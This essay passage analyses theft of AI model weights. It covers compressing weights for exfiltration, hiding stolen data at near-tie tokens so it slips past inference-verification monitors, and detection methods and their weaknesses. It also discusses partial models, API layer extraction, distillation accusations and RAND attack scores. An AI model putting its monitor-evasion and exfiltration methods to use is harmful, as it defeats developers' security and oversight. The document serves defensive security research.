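The study also suggests that Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and fit in less than 1 GB. This estimate is an extrapolation from reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. The researchers lacked the resources to fully evaluate the Llama 3 models and did not test the compressed model on any task.

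The researchers found that reconstruction error fell as models grew, and took this as evidence that larger models are easier to compress. But their error measure also falls when the weights are smaller, as they often are in larger networks. Setting every weight to zero in a model with small weights would produce only a small error, but the model would be useless. The 14-fold result for Qwen2-1.5B is much better supported, because the researchers ran that model and measured its answers.

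If the same compression worked on the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, its size would be:

1 trillion parameters × 1.15 bits ÷ 8 = about 144 GB

The model would then be 3.6 times the size of the 40 GB code theft, instead of 25 times. At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer would take 13 days instead of 93. With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of finishing would rise from 39 to about 87 per cent. A code thief can also compress the files. If the 40 GB of code shrank to a third of its size, the compressed model would still be about 11 times as large.

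Some models have less room to shrink. Kimi K3's weights already take up about 4.5 bits each, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would make the files only about four times smaller. Further compression may also degrade a model already adapted to low precision more than it degraded the 16-bit models in the experiment.

The study's estimates of theft time assume 32-fold compression, which would leave half a bit per parameter. Even the smallest version of Qwen2-1.5B in the table, which lost 8 points, used more than that. At 1.15 bits per parameter, stealing the study's 1.8-trillion-parameter model through text replies would take 431 days instead of 188, and the chance of success would fall from 83 to 65 per cent.

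Compression also makes extra work for the thief. The calculations have to run on the victim's servers, where staff might notice them, and the study's estimates leave out this risk. Repairing the model afterwards requires training it, which demands more from the hardware than running it does. A state could probably afford the necessary hardware, but a small criminal group might not be able to.

Developers can also compress their models' replies, which allows a tighter cap on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues shrank chat replies to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of replies per day, *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that this would raise the minimum time for a theft from one day to ten. The estimate assumes that the thief takes the full 1 TB, but one who takes a 144 GB version could finish in about a day and a half.

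A more extreme scheme keeps the strong model inside the protected area and lets it send out only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model's questions. Stealing 1 TB could then take 250 days, but the scheme often fails to produce a good reply and is not ready for use.

### Changing the weights to protect them

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also tests three defences that alter the weights, one of which makes them harder to compress. Compression relies on patterns, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for weights that varied together. The resulting weights were 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. On a 144 GB file, that would add at most about 14 GB, or 32 hours of transfer at 1 Mbit/s, which is a small delay for an extra round of training.

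Another defence, which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights while the model runs. It uses the attention layers, the parts of a network that relate the tokens in a text to each other. Each has two tables of weights, *Q* and *K*, and the scores it computes depend only on their product. The server can therefore change both tables with a matrix *R* without affecting the model's behaviour:

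(*R*⁻ᵀ*Q*)ᵀ(*RK*) = *Q*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*RK* = *Q*ᵀ*K*

An intruder who copied the weights slowly would get pieces from different periods that did not fit together, but could line them up by using the product, which never changes, as a fixed reference. The researchers did this for one layer and recovered its function after a few dozen steps of training. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief, but they concluded that it was not enough on its own. Adding noise to the weights made alignment harder, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6 per cent, and a skilled attacker could filter it out.

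The researchers preferred the remaining defence, a forensic watermark. They made slight changes to the weights of one layer to hide a 128-bit message recording the time and the server that copy came from. Creating the mark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, so a company could quickly give every server's copy its own mark. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the full message.

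The thief in the compression experiment would damage the watermark far more than the watermark test did, by discarding most of the detail in the weights and then training the model on about 800 times as many tokens. The test also did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark only helps once someone finds the stolen copy, as happened with Miqu, so it would be of little use against a state that kept the model to itself.

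### Checking replies against a second calculation

A developer can also look for stolen data in the replies that leave its servers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks a token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a second computer runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, it should pick the same tokens.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a monitoring system in which the service logs every prompt, reply and seed. An isolated server recalculates a random sample of the replies, and the security team investigates any large differences.

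Even honest replies do not always match, because computers round numbers, and two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the server picks. In the researchers' experiments, this could happen at only about 2 per cent of tokens. An intruder can hide data at those tokens, because a deliberate change there looks like a rounding error.

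The researchers calculated the most data that an intruder could send without triggering the check. If the checking server would accept *k* different tokens at some point in a reply, the choice between them can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits. That is one bit for two acceptable tokens and zero bits for one, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary. The researchers did not stage thefts and count how many they caught, so the study has no detection rate.

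The researchers tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats. For the largest model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the replies could otherwise carry. The researchers estimate that a theft that would have taken two days would then take more than a year.

That estimate assumes an intruder who could fill every reply with stolen data, but such replies would be gibberish that even a simple filter would catch. An intruder who hides data in normal-looking text is already much slower. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes this intruder can send about 5 bits per word, and compared with that rate, the check would slow the theft roughly 50-fold instead of 200-fold.

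The estimate also assumes that the weights cannot be compressed. If a service sends 1 TB of replies per day, 0.5 per cent of that is 5 GB. At 5 GB per day, the full 1 TB model would take 200 days to steal, but the 144 GB version would take 29.

The check takes fairly little compute because the checking server can process a finished reply in one pass, while the original server had to produce it one token at a time and used its hardware three to five times less efficiently. The check also needs only a sample of replies. If 1 per cent of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, though the check still has to recognise it. The same comparison can reveal software faults, and *DiFR* (2025), a companion study, uses it to test whether a provider is running the model and settings it promised. A company might therefore install such a system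 even if it were not very worried about theft.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The study's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. The rate applies to each token, so if errors were independent, a rate of 0.01 per cent would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of 500-token replies, and a rate of 1 per cent nearly all of them.

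The system also works only if the intruder does not control the logs, the checking server or the choice of seeds. It does not detect data sent out in other ways, such as through the timing of replies. The experiments did not include speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts text and the large one checks it.

### Adding up weak evidence

The 2025 study left companies to decide how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 study's rule classes as dangerous. Nearly every harmless series of 250 replies set off an alarm. The policy also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because this intruder sent only likely tokens, which the rule classes as suspicious but not dangerous.

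Their alternative collects weak evidence over many replies. It looks for mismatches at points where the leading tokens were not close to a tie, since rounding errors rarely cause these. A running score starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by:

1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often harmless replies contain one, and *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 10 per cent and *λ* is 5, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it.

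With harmless traffic, the score does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200, the level that triggers the alarm, is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 for a poor estimate of *q*, which makes the total risk of a false alarm at most 1 per cent. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close to a tie".

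This method detected an intruder who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 simulated series on each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. It raised no false alarms in the tests. An intruder who knew the seed was much harder to catch because they could make changes only at near-ties. The table shows the share of these attacks that the monitor detected within 250 replies, with the hidden data in bits per token in brackets.

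| Model | Slowest attack | Medium attack | Fastest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Harmless mismatches were three to four times as common in these models as in the other two, which made it easier for the intruder to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. But many of the largest open models use this design, so the poor results for these two matter more than their small size suggests.

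Even the undetected attacks were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder who controlled every reply from a service that sends 1 TB of text per day would extract about 1.9 GB per day and need about 76 days to steal the 144 GB model. If the intruder's accomplices could read only 0.2 per cent of the replies, the highest share that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers, the theft would take about a century.

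A 256-bit cryptographic key, by contrast, would fit into about 8,400 tokens, the length of a long article. The check therefore protects a large model far better than it protects a password or a short piece of valuable code.

The staged attacks also needed the service to return token probabilities with its replies. Anthropic's interface does not offer them, OpenAI does not list them among GPT-5.6's features, and Google is phasing them out. An intruder could manage without them, but would probably have to send data more slowly.

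The monitor has to learn normal traffic patterns from a server known to be clean. If an intruder were already inside, as one may have been at F5 for more than a year, the company could treat the intruder's changes as normal. The company would also have to repeat the measurements whenever it changed its model, hardware or software.

### Rounding errors on a busy service

None of the researchers tested their monitoring on a commercial service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran one request at a time, but a busy service processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the rounding.

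In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. The replies diverged at about 5 per cent of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B run on the researchers' own equipment. The two models differ, so the use of a live service may not account for the whole gap. But if live services are this much noisier, a company would have to accept more false alarms or let more hidden data through.

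*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a possible way to avoid that choice. The hardware, the software and the way the server ran the calculation largely determine rounding errors, even though the errors can look random. Cankaya found that someone with the right records can reproduce the results bit for bit without slowing the service, and can imitate one type of NVIDIA chip on another. This works only if the software avoids certain operations whose order can vary from run to run.

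If the company could compare exact results, any mismatch would point to a fault or tampering, and an intruder could no longer disguise changes as rounding errors. But the company would need a trustworthy record of how the server ran each calculation. An intruder who controlled that server might be able to falsify the record, unless another system could confirm it independently.

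## What part of a codebase or part of a model is worth

When a company cuts off a transfer halfway, the intruder keeps whatever has already left the network. Half of a codebase may include everything the intruder wanted, while half of a model's weights may not work at all.

### Reading code and running weights

A single source file can contain a flaw, a live password or a secret method, and a thief can use any of these without the rest of the codebase. Suppose a codebase has *m* serious flaws, each in a different file, and a thief copies a random fraction *f* of the files. The chance that the copy contains at least one flaw is:

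1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

With 20 flaws, a thief who copies 5 per cent of the code at random has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. Copying 10 per cent raises the chance to 88 per cent, and copying 20 per cent raises it to 99 per cent, so the remaining four fifths of the code add almost nothing to the chance. The thief still has to find the flaw in the copied code, but an intruder who searches before copying, as in the SolarWinds case, should do better than these figures.

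Part of a codebase is worth much less to a thief who wants to run the code than to one who wants to read it. A program that lacks an essential file won't build, so someone who wanted to sell a copy of F5's product would need nearly all of its code. In the recorded cases, the thieves seem to have wanted to read the code.

Weights are useful mainly for running the model, and a thief can learn little by reading a few million of them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that part of a model is "far less valuable" than the whole. Its formula counts a theft as a failure if the defender notices it before all the data has left, so stealing 95 per cent of the weights counts the same as stealing none. The paper does not test this assumption. The closest evidence comes from experiments on pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller.

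### Models with layers missing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own contribution to the result so far:

output of a layer = input to the layer + the layer's contribution

If a layer contributes little, the next layer receives nearly the same input without it, and the model may cope with the loss. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), using open models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion weights. They ran sample text through each model and deleted the block of neighbouring layers that changed its input least. They then repaired the model with a small amount of training, on at most 328 million tokens.

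Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, kept most of its score on the MMLU multiple-choice test until 40 to 50 per cent of its layers were removed. Its score then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Other models dropped after losing a smaller share of their layers, about 35 per cent for Mistral 7B and 20 per cent for the Qwen family.

These results overstate what an incomplete model can do. Llama-2-70B got worse on a test of school mathematics and a test of common-sense reasoning as soon as any layers were missing. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers hold much of a model's knowledge, while the deeper ones do more of the reasoning. A thief with the shallow half might therefore have a model that remembers facts but handles long problems badly, and much of a frontier model's value comes from solving long problems.

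One of their experiments comes closer to a real theft, because its rule for choosing which layers to delete doesn't require running the complete model. The researchers deleted the deepest layers, except the very last, without measuring which ones mattered. Without repair, scores fell quickly towards the level of random guessing, but with repair they were about as good as when the layers were chosen by measurement.

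Someone who held the first half of a model's layers and could afford some training might therefore recover part of its ability. However, the researchers kept the last layer, which they found to be important. If the files left the victim's network in layer order, a thief whose transfer stopped halfway would lack that layer.

### Models with experts missing

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has a pool of blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Most experts are idle at any moment, so it might seem that a thief could do without many of them.

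Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, tested a way of choosing which experts to keep. They ran text through the whole model and scored each expert as follows:

score = average of (router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output)

The average covers only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. This protects specialists that the model rarely uses but depends on when it does. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring experts and did no repair training.

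In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) compared this method with several others, including random choice, on two newer models. The table shows the percentage of coding problems each model solved with half its experts. The well-chosen halves come from the best method for each model. For Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, the poorly chosen half is the experts the model used most often. For the other two models, it is a random half, with scores averaged over three draws.

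| Model | Weights | All experts | Well-chosen half | Poorly chosen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36 billion | 89.0 | 89.6 | 26.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 92.7 | 89.0 | 14.2 |

The scores in the top two rows average several coding tests, and those in the bottom two come from one easier test, so scores can only be compared within a row. In each row, the two halves are the same size, but one is nearly as good as the whole model and the other is close to useless.

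A random half of a model's experts performs badly partly because the experts the router would normally pick are often missing. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, and the router picks eight of them for each token. With a random half missing, the chance that all eight remain is only about 0.35 per cent per layer. The router has to use substitutes in almost every layer, and the errors build up as the model generates text.

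The result also depends on which experts are kept, not only on the number of substitutions. When Jha kept a well-chosen quarter of this model's experts, the reduced model still solved 78.7 per cent of the problems, even though the full model would have given about half or more of the router's weight to the missing experts. With a random quarter, it could not complete a one-line function.

Even the well-chosen halves lost abilities outside coding. Kimi K2's average on multiple-choice tests fell from 78.0 to 64.3 per cent, and its score for using software tools in multi-turn conversations fell by more than half. Jha selected experts mostly with programming text, and the resulting model was much worse at predicting general conversation. That might not matter to a thief who wanted only a programming assistant, but other uses would need a different half of the model.

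Losing a quarter of the experts can also do serious damage. With three quarters of its experts, Kimi K2 solved 64.0 per cent of the coding problems when the experts were well chosen, but 28.4 per cent when the researchers kept the most frequently used ones. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for good selections, with the best results at about three quarters of the experts, results level with the full model at about half, and a steeper decline below that.

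Some models don't collapse when the selection is poor. In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025), deleting a random half of the experts in Mixtral, an older model with only eight large experts per layer, lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Using an earlier selection method to choose which half to delete lowered it by 14. That is a big loss, but a thief might still have some use for the model.

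### What an interrupted thief would have

The researchers could examine the whole model before choosing what to delete, but an interrupted thief has only what they had copied by then. The randomly chosen halves are therefore a better guide to an incomplete theft than the carefully chosen ones.

An intruder who controlled a server could try to select experts there, but the calculations would take time on machines that the company may be watching. The best selection method also varies between models. The one that worked best on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered Gemma's score by 16.5 points, and the one that worked best on Gemma made Qwen collapse when Jha kept only a quarter of the experts. Jha found this out only by testing the finished models.

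A thief also has little reason to choose half a model on purpose. Jha found that storing all of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at about 3 bits per weight took less space than storing a well-chosen half at 8 bits. The complete version did significantly better on one coding test and about equally well on another. A capable thief with limited time would probably take a less precise copy of the whole model, so an incomplete copy is more likely the result of an interruption than a plan.

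The thief might try to repair the copy. Jha repaired the well-chosen quarter of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by training it on the full model's answers to 1,863 prompts. This took less than three hours on one desktop machine and raised its coding score from 78.7 to 84.1 per cent. A thief would not have the full model, but might collect similar answers from the developer's public service. A developer that has interrupted a theft therefore has some reason to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. But Jha did not try to repair a random selection, which performs much worse before any repair.

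If a company splits a model across eight chips, each chip may hold a slice of every weight matrix in the network. A thief who copied one chip would then be missing part of every layer, rather than whole layers or experts. None of these experiments tested that case. An eighth of the model is also much less than the smallest share that any of the pruned models needed to work well.

The assumption in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* is reasonable for an arbitrary half of a large mixture-of-experts model, but too simple for a nearly complete copy. The damage depends on which weights are missing, so the formula could treat the last few per cent of the weights as less important than the first half. It would be wrong to assume that half the weights give an intruder half the model's value.

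A late response to a theft is more worthwhile for model weights than for source code. A company that stops a transfer of weights halfway may have protected most of the model's value, but half a codebase may already contain the flaw or key the thief was looking for.

The protection lasts only while the thief can't get the rest. Stored weights do not change, so an intruder could take half of a model this month and return for the other half next year. The developer would have to secure its copies of that model for as long as it kept them, even after moving customers to a newer one.

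### Older checkpoints, add-ons and missing software

An older checkpoint is a complete model, so its value depends on how good the model was when the developer saved it. A checkpoint saved before post-training may contain most of the finished model's knowledge but follow instructions poorly, and it may have no safeguards for a thief to remove. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe post-training as usually a cheap way to improve a model greatly, so a thief with skilled staff could add much of what was missing.

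A fine-tuning add-on such as a LoRA is all a thief needs to steal if the underlying model is public. If the model is private, the add-on is of little use alone, because it describes changes to weights the thief does not have.

Weights are still valuable without the developer's serving code, because free programs can run many kinds of model. The thief lacks the developer's methods for running the model quickly and cheaply, and perhaps the software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both as algorithmic insights. The stolen model might therefore be slower, more expensive and less capable in practice than it is on the developer's own service.

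### Recovering the final layer from outside

Outsiders can sometimes recover a small part of a model without entering the developer's network. Carlini and colleagues obtained the final layer of a commercial model through its public interface and described the method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The final layer multiplies a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, by a large table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can vary only in a limited number of ways. Someone who collects enough of these scores can work out the width and, apart from a choice of coordinates, the table itself.

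An outsider who recovers only a model's final layer still lacks nearly all of the model. In a trillion-parameter model with a width of 8,000 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that layer would have 1.2 billion weights, about 0.1 per cent of the total. It cannot answer questions on its own. The model's width may be worth more than the layer's weights, because a developer might want to keep that architectural detail secret.

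The recommended defences focus on logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. A provider could remove the setting, but this would affect customers who use it to control a model's output. It could also replace the setting with a list of banned tokens, or add false dimensions to the final layer, which would make the model look wider than it is.

OpenAI made a narrower change. In February 2024, its interface returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and customers could use logit bias to influence which tokens appeared in that list. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), which had relied on the same feature for a different purpose, reports that logit bias no longer affected the list by March. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to this kind of research, but the paper does not give the company's reason.

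A provider can block this route by changing what its interface returns, and leading providers have since further restricted access to token probabilities. They cannot restrict access to the answers in the same way, because customers pay for them.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

The value of distillation grows gradually with the number of answers collected, much as the value of stolen code grows with the amount copied. A thousand good answers on programming may improve a model slightly, and a million may improve it a lot, but there is no minimum number needed for them to be useful. The distiller can also collect answers only on the subjects where its own model is weak.

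On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models without permission. The agencies allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

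In the advisory, the agencies allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They also accuse MiniMax of extracting reasoning and programming skills for its M2 model. They allege that the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers, and spread their requests over many routes so that no single provider would see the full pattern.

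China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The six companies do not appear to have answered publicly in detail.

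At least one of the advisory's details cannot be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling other models between late 2024 and mid-2025. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models, but these came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 early that year. The mistake does not disprove the broader accusation, but it makes the advisory's claims about which models were used to train which less reliable.

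American developers had made similar accusations. Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to count the exchanges, but it also competes with the companies it accused.

That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens of about four characters, the answers would total 64 GB, a small fraction of the size of a 1 TB model. Every answer was also an intended output of the service. Capping outgoing data or checking replies for hidden data would therefore be a poor defence against distillation. The agencies instead recommend looking for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers sent to suspected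 distillers.

Distillation is an imperfect substitute for the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals. A White House memo of April 2026 similarly said that distilled models did not match the full abilities of American ones but could sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A cheaper model that is nearly as good can still take customers from the original developer.

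Distillation also requires more resources than using stolen weights. The six companies already had chips, engineers and models of their own to improve, and a criminal group without these could do little with 16 million answers. But a distiller can start again whenever the developer releases a better model, while someone who steals weights has to break in again. The developer can close the distiller's accounts, but it cannot take back the answers it has already sent.

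### A working model or the means to build one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the immediate use of stolen weights from the "generative advantage" of a stolen insight. They conclude that some insights are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

The value of part of a codebase or model depends on who steals it. A group that cannot train a large model might have no use for a stolen training method except to sell it. For a company with plenty of chips and a weaker model, the same method might be worth more than a rival's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect the value of a stolen insight to vary more between thieves than the value of stolen weights.

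Training code lies between the two. A complete system may run to tens of thousands of lines, so it is harder to steal than an idea that fits into a few sentences, but it saves the thief the work of turning ideas into software. A stolen half might not run, but an experienced engineer could still read it and learn which methods the developer had chosen.

The RAND argument has two weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure how much damage the theft of any insight would do, so their comparison rests on reasoning without figures. They also draw the line between immediate and generative value too sharply, because weights offer both to a well-equipped company or state. Weights can reveal some of the insights that produced them, as the researchers acknowledge elsewhere. A thief could also use a stolen model to produce unlimited training data for a new one, and the developer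 could not stop this by closing accounts.

How soon a thief can use a stolen model also depends on their hardware. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs more than 1.5 TB of fast memory to run at full speed, and serving millions of people takes many such copies. A small group could rent enough hardware to use a stolen model itself, but it could not easily compete with the developer.

### How fast each target dates

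Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask two questions about the shelf life of an insight: how soon something better will replace it, and how soon someone else will discover it independently. Some insights give their owners an advantage for only weeks, others for years. The same questions apply to the other targets, though the answers differ.

| Target | What reduces its value to a thief |
|---|---|
| Passwords and keys in code | The company replaces them, sometimes within hours |
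| Details of unfixed flaws | The company publishes a fix and customers install it |
| Source code of a product | The company gradually rewrites it; old flaws may survive for years |
| Model weights | Better models appear, or others release equally good weights |
| Algorithmic insights | Others publish or rediscover them, or a better method replaces them |

Figures in the 2026 RAND study give a rough idea of how quickly weights become outdated. Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 15-fold a year. Someone who stole the world's best model would therefore expect the leaders to be well ahead a year later.

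The cost of catching up without stealing falls too. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two, even if chips became no cheaper. The amount a thief would save on training by stealing the model is roughly the same, so it also shrinks quickly. The estimate is based on progress between 2012 and 2023 and leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

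An insight can hold its value for longer because it improves whatever its owner trains next. The transformer, which dates from 2017, is still the network design behind the leading language models. But its inventors published it, so anyone who had stolen it would have had an exclusive advantage only until publication. Developers have since become more secretive, so a stolen insight may now stay valuable for longer.

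Stolen weights become outdated, but for some thieves this hardly matters. A company that wants to sell a stolen model needs it to be competitive, while someone who wants to use it for cyberattacks or weapons research only needs it to be good enough. The model does not become less capable when a better one appears. Defenders may fix the software flaws it can find, but knowledge that helps with a dangerous biological experiment could remain useful for many years.

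## Which intrusion tactics carry over to weights and which must change

An intruder can break in the same way to steal a model's weights as to steal source code. The thefts differ after that because weights are stored in fewer places, fewer accounts can open them, and the files are much larger. The table compares the main tactics, assuming the developer keeps its weights on servers and not on employees' laptops.

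| Group | Tactic | Against source code | Against weights | What defenders gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Deceiving staff | One developer's login may open the repository | The login gives a foothold | Nothing at entry |
| Carries over | Stolen credentials and session tokens | Often enough to read the code | Enough only if the account can open the weights | Fewer accounts to guard closely |
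| Carries over | Flaws in internet-facing equipment | A way into the network | The same | Nothing at entry |
| Carries over | Compromised suppliers | A way in, or a way to alter the product | The same, sometimes starting close to the weights | More specialised suppliers to check |
| Carries over | Recruited insiders | Almost any developer will do | Someone with access, or who can weaken a control | Fewer people to watch |
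| Needs adapting | Moving from a developer's account to the target | Often unnecessary | Takes further steps and other accounts | More chances to notice |
| Needs adapting | Collecting data in one place | A few files look like ordinary work | Hundreds of gigabytes need somewhere to go | Volume is visible, though routine copying can mask it |
| Needs adapting | Slow removal over a long stay | Rarely needed | A newer model may appear before the transfer ends | Time to respond, if someone is watching |
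| Needs adapting | An insider's memory or notes | Can carry a method or an idea | Cannot carry weights | Departing staff take no weights in their heads |
| More important | Software that serves models | Usually holds finished programs, not source code | Has to read the complete weights | Young software to secure |
| More important | Cloud and hardware operators | May host the repository | May reach weights on disk or in memory | Dependence on other companies' staff and machines |
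| More important | Physical access to data centres | A laptop is an easier target | Avoids limits on the network | Guards and searches become necessary |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes weight theft as in many ways an ordinary security problem, while *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* stresses how much the servers that run frontier models differ from standard networks. Both papers assume an intruder who already controls the server, so neither tests how hard it is to gain that control. Evidence about the earlier stages of an attack comes from expert judgment and investigations of ordinary break-ins.

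### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores each of its 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds, in steps of 20 percentage points from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). The table shows scores for a selection of the vectors, with attackers ranging from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5).

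| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws in software that the victim has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
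| Expanding access after entry | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompts that make a model run an attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

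RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if the attack does not itself obtain them. Taking over an account that leads to further access counts, but running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not. The estimate also allows for attackers who could use a method but would not accept its cost or risk. Each score describes the most capable attacker in the class for that method, so an OC3 score may refer to an insider in one row and a crime syndicate in another.

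It would be a mistake to multiply the scores to find the chance of a complete theft. RAND's estimate for each method already includes the attacker's ability to carry out any attacks that must come before it, so multiplying would count the early steps twice. Repeated attempts do raise the risk. If five groups independently tried a method with a score of 2, the chance that at least one succeeded would be between 67 and 92 per cent:

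1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67 and 1 − (1 − 0.4)^5 = 0.92

To set the scores, RAND had experts give their own estimates, then comment on drafts, and finally discuss the scores with each other in workshops. RAND disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not use a method it had already used several times.

RAND's scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, the lowest level. Leading AI developers are probably better protected, since even the critical reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating the chance of a successful theft from one of these companies. For example, RAND gives crime syndicates and insiders a 3 for accessing a company's devices outside its premises, but a stolen laptop is much less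 useful against a developer that keeps its weights only on servers.

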